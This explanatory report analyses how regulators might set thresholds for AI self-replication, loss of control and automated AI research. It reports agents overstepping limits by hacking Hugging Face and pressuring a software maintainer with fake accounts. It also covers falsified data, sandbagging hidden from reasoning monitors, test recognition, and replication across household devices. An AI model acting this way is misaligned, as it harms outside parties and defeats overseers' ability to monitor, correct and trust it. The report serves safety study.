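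In October, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a model could survive on cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reports that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese model, could do the whole sequence. It took over all eight machines on a test network in four runs out of five, and seven machines in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. However, GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller model rather than itself. The researchers had also removed some of the security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected that small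 models, if they kept improving at their past rate, would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and thought that small models able to spread their own weights might follow soon after.

### Adding up the steps

The small models in Anthropic's study were affected by a problem common to all tests of component abilities. Suppose a full run needs five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model will complete all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even though it looks competent at each step.

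That figure assumes one attempt and no help. Changing either assumption changes the answer a lot.

| What the model is allowed | Chance of a complete run |
|---|---|
| One try, no help | 33% |
| A person does one of the five steps | 41% |
| Three tries at the whole run | 70% |
| One retry at any step that fails | 82% |

The figure in the last row is so high because a step now fails only if the model gets it wrong twice, which happens 4% of the time. But these calculations assume that a failed try has no consequences and that each try is independent of the others. Outside a laboratory, a failed break-in may alert someone who then locks the machine. And a model that fails because it cannot pass an identity check will probably fail the same check on the next try.

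The worm experiment shows both effects. Its agents gained control of the target in 44% of attempts and installed a copy in 88% of those cases, so about 39% of attempts succeeded overall. (Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used slightly different figures and got about 37%.) The worm still reached 62% of the machines, because different copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed. But if each attempt had had an independent 39% chance of success, five tries per machine would have taken more than 90% of them. In the experiment, the spread slowed as difficult machines made up more of those remaining.

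Success rates also varied with the help agents received. The 88% success rate for installation depended on tools that Guan and colleagues wrote after finding that agents kept making errors without them. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the Anthropic study, letting each generation leave notes for the next raised the success rate for installation from 45% to as much as 84%. An evaluator who left out the notes would have concluded that the model usually failed at this step, even though it could usually succeed with them.

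### Whether replication alone would be a catastrophe

METR called this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The worry is more about a population of agents than any single copy. If agents can earn or steal enough computing power to run more agents, their number can grow, and switching off one company's servers won't shut them all down.

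Zhou and Freeman point out that a model spread across household devices could be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off and could work out unfamiliar devices for itself. They advised making systems harder to infect, but also said to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

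A population of copies that is hard to shut down is not necessarily dangerous, however, and Anthropic's own figures suggest it might be weak. The researchers bought 15 television boxes for $55 each and ran a model of 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so it would need more than 15 minutes to write a short email. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, once included more than two million machines. The researchers estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but together they would have roughly the computing power of 40 datacentre chips, which a small company can rent.

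So replication probably becomes catastrophic only in combination with something else. The copies might be able to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid, which a list of weapons would already cover, or they might get hold of far better hardware than television boxes. Replication would mean that people could no longer correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. This is serious, but it worsens other dangers more than it creates one of its own, so it adds little danger if the model has no other dangerous abilities.

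### How developers downgraded the threshold

Developers at first treated replication as a major danger. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made it a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards, which meant stricter security and controls on use. OpenAI's original framework listed self-replication "with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, and Google DeepMind tested for what it called self-proliferation. As late as March 2025, Pan and colleagues wrote that all three companies placed replication at the highest level of risk.

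By then Anthropic had already reduced replication to a "checkpoint", a result that only calls for more evaluation. The following month OpenAI moved it to its research categories, and it stopped holding up OpenAI's releases. In 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy.

The companies downgraded the threshold while AISI's scores rose from almost nothing to more than 60%, so a suspicious reader will conclude that they did it because their models were about to reach it. That may be partly true. But Anthropic's reason, that these abilities did not need the stricter safeguards, has held up fairly well, since a model that anyone can download now passes a version of the test and no known catastrophe has followed. OpenAI's reason, that the threat models were immature, is weaker now because the experiments of 2026 show fairly concretely how a replicating model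 could spread, although they still don't explain how the spreading would kill anyone.

### What pass mark a regulator could write

The simplest rule would use scores on component tasks. A statute could, for instance, set the threshold at a score above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have met that threshold in 2025, when AISI thought no model was likely to replicate under real conditions. A higher threshold would help a little, but testing the steps separately cannot show whether a model can combine them.

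A rule based on whole runs would be better. It might cover any model that leaves a working copy on a machine it was not given access to in at least, say, one run in ten. The drafter would then have to fix the conditions, because each of them can move the result across the line:

- how well defended the target machines are
- which tools the evaluators supply, and whether copies may leave notes
- how many tries count as one run
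- whether the model must copy its own weights or may copy another's
- whether a refusal counts as a failure

Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%. It seems right to leave refusals out when the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads the model can easily train it to stop refusing. Small samples also make the results uncertain. Qwen3.6-27B's 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 47%, so with a pass mark of 30%, a developer and a regulator could run the same test honestly and reach opposite verdicts. A thousand runs would narrow the range to about three points either way. All these scores also assume that the model is trying to succeed, but a model that recognises the test might not try.

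None of this measures survival, which is what the threat model is about. A better measure would be the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, much as epidemiologists count the new cases that each case of a disease produces. If a copy makes another every four days and defenders remove copies after three days on average, the population dies out. If removal takes eight days, each copy leaves two successors and the population grows. But removal time depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so the same model could average more than one new copy per copy in a year of poor security and less than one the next. Nobody can responsibly release a model to measure this. Evaluators can imitate a hostile setting, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) did with an automated process that periodically shut down some of the services an agent was running.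 But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* warns that responsible researchers may be unable to run truly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities.

A legislator could therefore set a threshold for replication in a laboratory, and it would meet most of the requirements for an entry on a regulator's list. Refusing a licence only because a model reached the threshold would be hard to justify, given how easy the test machines are and how little harm replication does without other abilities. The threshold would work better as Anthropic's checkpoint did, by requiring a closer examination of what else the model can do and how well the developer protects the weights. The examination would have to come before release. If a regulator found today that Qwen3.6-27B was above the threshold, it could perhaps get Alibaba to take down the download page,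 but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

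## Why ability alone does not show whether a model will escape control

In most replication tests, researchers told a model to copy itself and watched whether it managed, which measures ability. To escape in practice, a model also needs an opportunity, such as an internet connection or a password within reach, and a propensity to use it. A capability threshold covers only ability, so it is a poor way to identify which models will escape.

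The risk that a model escapes is roughly the product of its ability, opportunity and propensity. Suppose two models have the same opportunities to escape. The stronger one would succeed in 80% of its attempts but makes one only once in 10,000 tasks, while the weaker one would succeed in 10% of attempts but makes one in every 100 tasks. The weaker model would escape about once in 1,000 tasks and the stronger one about once in 12,500. A capability threshold set between them would block the stronger model, which is safer, and allow the weaker one. The threshold would still be useful as a first screen, since a model that cannot escape under any conditions needs no further study.

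### How the setting changes the result

A model's opportunity to escape control depends mostly on the developer, which decides what systems the model can reach, whether anyone watches it and how well the servers are secured. The same model, with the same capability score, might be harmless in a chat window but dangerous as an agent with administrator rights over the company's training computers.

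The setting also changes propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave the model simulated hacking challenges. Earlier attempts at each challenge had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra often attacked targets outside the challenge when its instructions did not mention the internet, but almost never did when they ruled out using it. OpenAI also tested its models on office tasks, with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval.

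| Test | Model | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outside targets in a simulated hacking challenge | GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised or harmful outcomes in office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Unauthorised or harmful outcomes in office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

If a regulator set the limit at 10%, Astra would fail the hacking test in the looser setting and pass it in the stricter one, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do the same on office tasks. The rule would therefore have to specify the setting. A developer would presumably prefer the setting its customers get, with every safeguard on. That setting is reasonable for judging the risk to customers, but developers often turn safeguards off for their own tests, and the worst known incidents happened during such tests.

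### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic define the danger

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) starts from ability and sets a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running. A model reaches the threshold if it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

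This is a "tracked" level, a category that version 3.1 introduced for harm that is significant but not severe. The same version merged misalignment, previously a separate, exploratory area, with automated AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, suggests that the company merged the two because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. That is plausible, but all the "critical" levels in the merged area concern research, so the framework has only the lower, tracked level for a model that escapes control in some other way.

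Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk and can consider the model's propensities and the company's safeguards. The company can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Ability is the easiest of the three to test, so it makes sense to use it as the trigger for examining the other two.

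The wording is much weaker than the structure. The GovAI commentary calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level. "Cannot rule out" also makes the result depend on how thoroughly someone has tested the model. On a strict reading, a model whose developer had run no tests would count as having reached the level, because the developer could rule out nothing. In practice the company decides whether its model has reached the level, and a court would have little to check that decision against.

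The rule also has a gap in coverage. Google DeepMind must decide that the risk is acceptable before it releases a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating research, but not before it develops the model further. OpenAI's agents started misbehaving during training and broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Neither the training nor the evaluation would clearly count as a deployment under Google DeepMind's definitions.

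Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives more weight to opportunity. The row of its threshold table on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings sets no score. It applies to AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly use that access for sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

This approach lets an inspector check access without knowing anything about a model's motives. The inspector could ask which systems the model can change and whether a person has to approve the changes. A regulator could turn the condition into a list of permissions, such as altering training code or security settings without approval. A company could then take a model out of the category by removing its access, which is a sensible incentive. But "plausible" excludes few models. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research by September 2026, so the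 company's best models presumably qualify, and their successors will too. If every leading model crosses the threshold, a regulator can use it to require developers to explain their safeguards, but not to identify the dangerous models.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July breach to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It had not applied the protections it uses for customers or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face to find them. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised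 message board.

The breach shows how hard it is to measure ability, opportunity and propensity separately. The board was an opportunity, but it also raised the agents' ability by letting them pool their work and do far more than any one of them could alone. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, put the number of agents involved at about 1,200. A test of one isolated agent would have missed most of this combined ability. Copies of the same model also behaved differently. Some judged the hacking unethical and left. Another hesitated over attacking an outside company, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI later found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in these tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

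Within days, critics argued that the models had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which would have required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels across many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both thought the models appeared to meet it. Johnson acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, since the flaws the agents had used might not include the most severe kind.

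OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the threshold. On 7 August it said that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High", one level down, but it did not name the research model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

The critics seem to interpret the second condition more accurately. The agents had even less guidance than that condition allows, because nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that 1,200 cooperating agents are not "a model", and the definition does not settle either point.

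A "Critical" rating would also have left out the most worrying part of the incident, which is that nobody asked for the attack. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the models had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, but that they were more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-5.6 Sol later played a smaller part in the breach. The second finding had given some warning of such behavior and was arguably more useful than the first, but none of the framework's three tracked categories has a threshold for it.

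### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI had a similar problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out the most they can do. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

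The set-up was partly to blame. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they must not do with it. A clear prohibition might have helped, as it did later with Astra.

### What OpenAI's follow-up test can show

After the breach, OpenAI built a test that recreates the incentive behind it. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. A well-behaved model should leave that system alone even when it fails at the assigned problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem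 only 1.3% of the time, so the planted answer would have helped it in nearly every run.

This is good evidence that the two models respond differently to the same temptation. It also suggests that training can change propensity. OpenAI penalises cheating in general during training but says it did not build training exercises to match this test, so Astra's restraint seems to have carried over from other tasks.

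The result is much weaker evidence about what Astra would do elsewhere. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted systems in unusually difficult hacking challenges. In AISI's fairly similar simulated challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. A regulator that used OpenAI's test as its only measure of propensity would have given Astra a perfect score.

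A score of zero is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Zero failures in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If 1,200 agents each had a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70%. In July one agent was sometimes enough, because it could post what it had found for the others to use.

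### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes a passing result harder to trust.

Apollo Research had three days to examine Astra before release, and OpenAI published the results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its written reasoning, Astra suspected it was being tested in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was or wasn't aligned.

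Apollo had reason to be cautious, because a model may be best at recognising the scenarios that offer the greatest temptation, which tend to look the most contrived. If it instead recognised half of its tests at random and always behaved well in those, its true rate of misbehaviour would be only twice the measured 0.17%, which is still small. Evaluators also detect awareness mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra can do a lot without writing anything down. AISI estimated that it could solve maths problems that take about 31 minutes of work with no written reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model like Astra might recognise a test and leave no trace of it.

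The same problem affects tests of ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. There is no evidence that Astra underperforms deliberately without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably. Even a threshold based only on capability therefore depends on the model's propensity to try its best.

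Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI noted that Astra sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation, and its 12% figure would be less alarming if it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake. Even that would not be very reassuring, because models can be wrong about what is fake. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

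### Other ways to study propensity

Propensity can still be studied, for example by making simulations so realistic that models rarely recognise them. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each in a reconstructed workspace. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret key inside a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, but excluding the tasks where either model did so made little difference to the comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulations that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use.

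These simulations are better evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work than a test with a planted temptation. But ordinary work offers few chances to escape, so they reveal less about what a model would do if it had one. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research in its tests. It declined to conclude that models never would in real conditions, partly because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

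Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reduce reliance on what the model writes. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes new monitoring that applies classifiers to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. OpenAI has made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. The method should work even on a model that writes little down. Its weakness is probably that a classifier has to learn which patterns accompany an escape attempt, and there have been few real attempts to learn from.

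Records of past incidents can supply some of those examples. They show what models did when the consequences were real, whatever the models believed at the time. Anthropic searched its test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. OpenAI reviewed its transcripts and calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the incident, so they might do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour.

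Records arrive too late to prevent the incident they describe, and their value depends on who decides what to examine. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. By the company's own account, its agents worked their way into one of its research clusters over the next six days and gained full administrator access on 19 July. A regulator with the power to demand the logs could have chosen which dates to examine.

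## How developers define the threshold for automated AI research

Developers want their models to do AI research, so a threshold has to specify how much automation is dangerous. The three leading developers have set theirs at different levels.

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026). Meeting either of Anthropic's two conditions is enough to reach its threshold, and the same is true of OpenAI's two conditions for "Critical".

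| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Its own staff | Not stated |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI abilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate seen without it | Not stated, though the earlier rate must cover at least three model generations |
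| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "Critical", by ability | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists | Presumably the best human researchers | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "Critical", by speed | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months |
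| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster | "Historical rates" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The human team | Not stated |

### Replacing researchers, helping them and speeding up progress

These definitions mix tests of whether AI can replace researchers, how much it helps them, and how fast AI is improving. A company could meet one test and be far from meeting the others.

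Anthropic's threshold would apply as soon as its models were able to replace its research staff, even if the company kept everyone on. Google DeepMind's automation level and OpenAI's "superhuman" agent are also defined by ability, though the details differ. An AI system that cost three times as much as the people it could replace would meet Anthropic's definition but presumably not Google DeepMind's, which requires "approximately comparable" costs. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" could mean every team, including those doing the hardest research at Google, or just one team, which might do fairly routine work.

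Full replacement of research staff is a demanding test. If AI did 95% of the research but people still chose the projects, it would not have replaced the staff, even though progress might be several times faster.

OpenAI's "High" level is reached when AI helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is easy to picture, since most research managers have worked with such an engineer, but people use AI too unevenly for "every researcher" to have a clear meaning. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that in August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Some researchers may have the equivalent of several assistants while their colleagues have less than one, and it is unclear from OpenAI's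 definition whether the threshold refers to the average.

Tests of progress address the danger most directly, which is that new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can check them. They are also the hardest to apply, because the developer has to choose a unit of progress, set a baseline and explain any change.

### What "double the rate" means

Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with an example in which a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year. These gains multiply, so the effective scale of its training grows 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Because progress compounds, 18-fold growth (2 × 9) would be only about 32% faster than the baseline (ln 18 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 1.32).

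AI can work on algorithms straight away, but it can't so easily produce more chips and power stations. On the same numbers, a company whose AI speeds up only the algorithms would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate. If computing power still grew threefold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient each year instead of three times, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

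Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing, because doubling the inputs to research need not double progress. A simple power law shows why:

rate of progress = (research labour)^α

If everything else, including computing power, stays the same and the exponent α is 1, doubling the labour doubles progress. If α is 0.5, doubling the labour gives only about 1.4 times the progress (2^0.5). Doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and a fivefold speed-up takes 25 times the labour. If α is 0.3, doubling progress takes about ten times the labour.

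An exponent below 1 is plausible because researchers share a limited supply of computing power and often pursue the same ideas. A thousand extra AI engineers would not help much if they were all waiting for the same chips. The exponent is uncertain, though, and might rise as AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. Kahn describes this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI's figure measures effort. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times what the people supply, and with an exponent of 0.5, progress would roughly double. If an agent's day were worth a quarter as much, progress would be about a third faster. The figure is therefore compatible with a company being at Anthropic's threshold or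 well short of it.

### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI calls its two conditions for "Critical" a leading indicator and a lagging indicator, terms economists use for signs that come before or after a change. The leading indicator is the superhuman research agent, which would exist before the acceleration it makes possible. The lagging indicator is the acceleration itself, once it has lasted several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its models o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies that the same step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

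*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the lagging indicator comes far too late. It takes "several months" to mean six, and assumes that research jumps straight from its 2024 pace to five times that pace and then gets no faster. Even on those assumptions, it concludes that roughly three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace would pass before OpenAI had to stop. Multiplying six months by five gives 30 months, or two and a half years. At four weeks per generation, those six months would produce six or seven generations of models. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions.

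| How research speeds up | Progress before the threshold, in years at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|
| Three months at five times the pace | 1.25 |
| Six months at five times the pace | 2.5 |
| A steady six-month climb to five times the pace, then six months there | 4 |
| Six months at ten times the pace | 5 |

The essay describes the sudden jump to a constant pace as a charitable assumption and predicts that research will keep accelerating to ten or twenty times the old pace. If research does accelerate that much, the lower rows are closer to what would happen.

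This is a strong objection to the lagging indicator, but either of OpenAI's two indicators is enough to meet the threshold. If a superhuman research agent appeared before research sped up, the company would have to halt development without waiting several months. The essay dismisses this possibility, partly because, it argues, a model that already does research better than the best people has arrived too late to act on. That seems too strong, because experiments take time. Even a superhuman agent might need months to change the pace of research, and stopping on the day it appeared would avoid most of the three years.

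The essay's more serious complaint about the leading indicator is that the framework describes it in four words and gives no benchmark, which leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom to decide when it has built such an agent. The company also has a reason to interpret "superhuman" strictly, because Kahn reports that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Thousands of merely competent agents might also speed up research fivefold without any one of them being superhuman, in which case only the lagging indicator would apply.

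The "High" level is supposed to give an earlier warning. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches it, the company will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security required for "Critical". But the only specific safeguard it lists for self-improvement at "High" is tighter security, which would not slow automated AI research.

A lagging indicator also depends on how fast a company chooses to develop its models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. A company that takes such precautions will struggle to produce a new generation every four weeks, however capable its models are. A regulator should not penalise the precautions, but it also should not take a slow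 month as proof that the ability is missing.

### How precisely anyone can measure a speed-up

The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement or explains how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of algorithms for the first stage of training doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval), a threefold range. The essay suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might fall within this uncertainty.

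It also criticises OpenAI for choosing a fivefold threshold when Anthropic chose a twofold one. These objections conflict, because a twofold change is harder to confirm than a fivefold one. Anthropic's threshold would catch an acceleration earlier, but a developer could more easily dispute the measurement.

The essay proposes halting development when a model's "time horizon", as METR measures it, passes two months, rather than measuring the speed of research. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The two-month figure, which the essay describes as somewhat arbitrary, is a guess at how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The essay's forecast was that models would reach this threshold in about two years at the pace of improvement in May 2026. The threshold would suit a regulator better than OpenAI's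 wording, because an outside body could run the test on a single model. But someone would have to build tasks that take a person two months, and the result would be only indirect evidence of whether research was accelerating.

### Why the cause of a speed-up matters

All three developers' tests consider whether AI is the cause of faster progress. OpenAI's definition requires the model to be "causing" the faster improvement, and Google DeepMind's requires the acceleration to result from using AI. Anthropic asks whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

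The cause of a doubling in the rate of AI progress matters because it affects whether progress keeps accelerating. A company that doubles its rate of progress by buying more chips will slow down again when it can no longer afford them. If AI systems doing the research caused the doubling, the faster progress yields better AI systems, which may speed up the research again. Anthropic's definition includes this feedback, since it also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

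To tell whether AI caused a speedup, the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. It can compare its current pace with its past pace, but it probably had fewer people and chips then, and the easiest discoveries may since have run out. Anthropic's standard of plausibility helps a little, because doubt about the cause then counts towards crossing the threshold. A court would still have to decide how plausible it must be that AI was the cause.

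Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into how a company works, rather than from a model alone. The same model might therefore speed up research a great deal at one company and hardly at all at another, which would be a further problem for a regulator that licenses models one at a time.

When Google DeepMind tests whether a model could help with weapons, it has to allow for outsiders who might try harder than its own evaluators to draw out the model's abilities. For AI research, it does not expect any outside group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence. This is reasonable, and better than relying on artificial tasks alone, but it means much of the evidence will be in developers' own records, and a regulator will have to depend on them.

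### How Anthropic's wording has changed

Anthropic has revised its definition four times in under two years.

| Date | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Fully automate entry-level AI research (lower threshold), or dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling" (higher threshold) |
| February 2026 | Be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
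| April 2026 | Be able to replace all research staff, or double the rate of progress expected without much help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same as in April, except that the rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

Some of the changes to the threshold clearly reflected learning. After the February revision, readers pointed out that "compress two years" could mean doubling the progress of AI abilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. These interpretations differ greatly if progress scales with the square root of productivity, because doubling productivity would then speed up progress by only 41%. Anthropic said that it had meant progress and rewrote the text. It publishes a list of changes with each version, and in July it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

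The timing of other changes looks worse. Two weeks after Anthropic conceded that the lower of its two thresholds was getting harder to rule out, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both with the more demanding "compress two years" test. In Anthropic's defence, it moved much of the lower threshold's duty to explain the risks from misaligned models to the policy's entry on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, which is easier to trigger.

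Anthropic's July revision also made the acceleration test harder to meet. Suppose chips become scarce and progress without AI would fall from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, but automated research keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because growing 9-fold in one year equals two years of 3-fold growth. This would count as a doubling under the April text but not under the July text, because the company has progressed that fast before. Growth would have to reach 81-fold a year to meet the July test.

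Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent but depends on the slowdown continuing. If chips became plentiful again and AI still doubled the rate, growth would jump directly to 81-fold. The July text also requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas the April wording was "could lead".

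Some changes broadened the threshold. In April, Anthropic added replacement of its staff as a separate way to cross it, and allowed itself to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic described this revision inconsistently. On its website, it said that the new wording did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's list of changes it mentioned "some substantive changes".

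The revisions look like honest attempts to define something hard to define, but a company deliberately changing the threshold so that its models wouldn't meet it could have made several of the same changes. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference, because Anthropic both writes the definition and is bound by it. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

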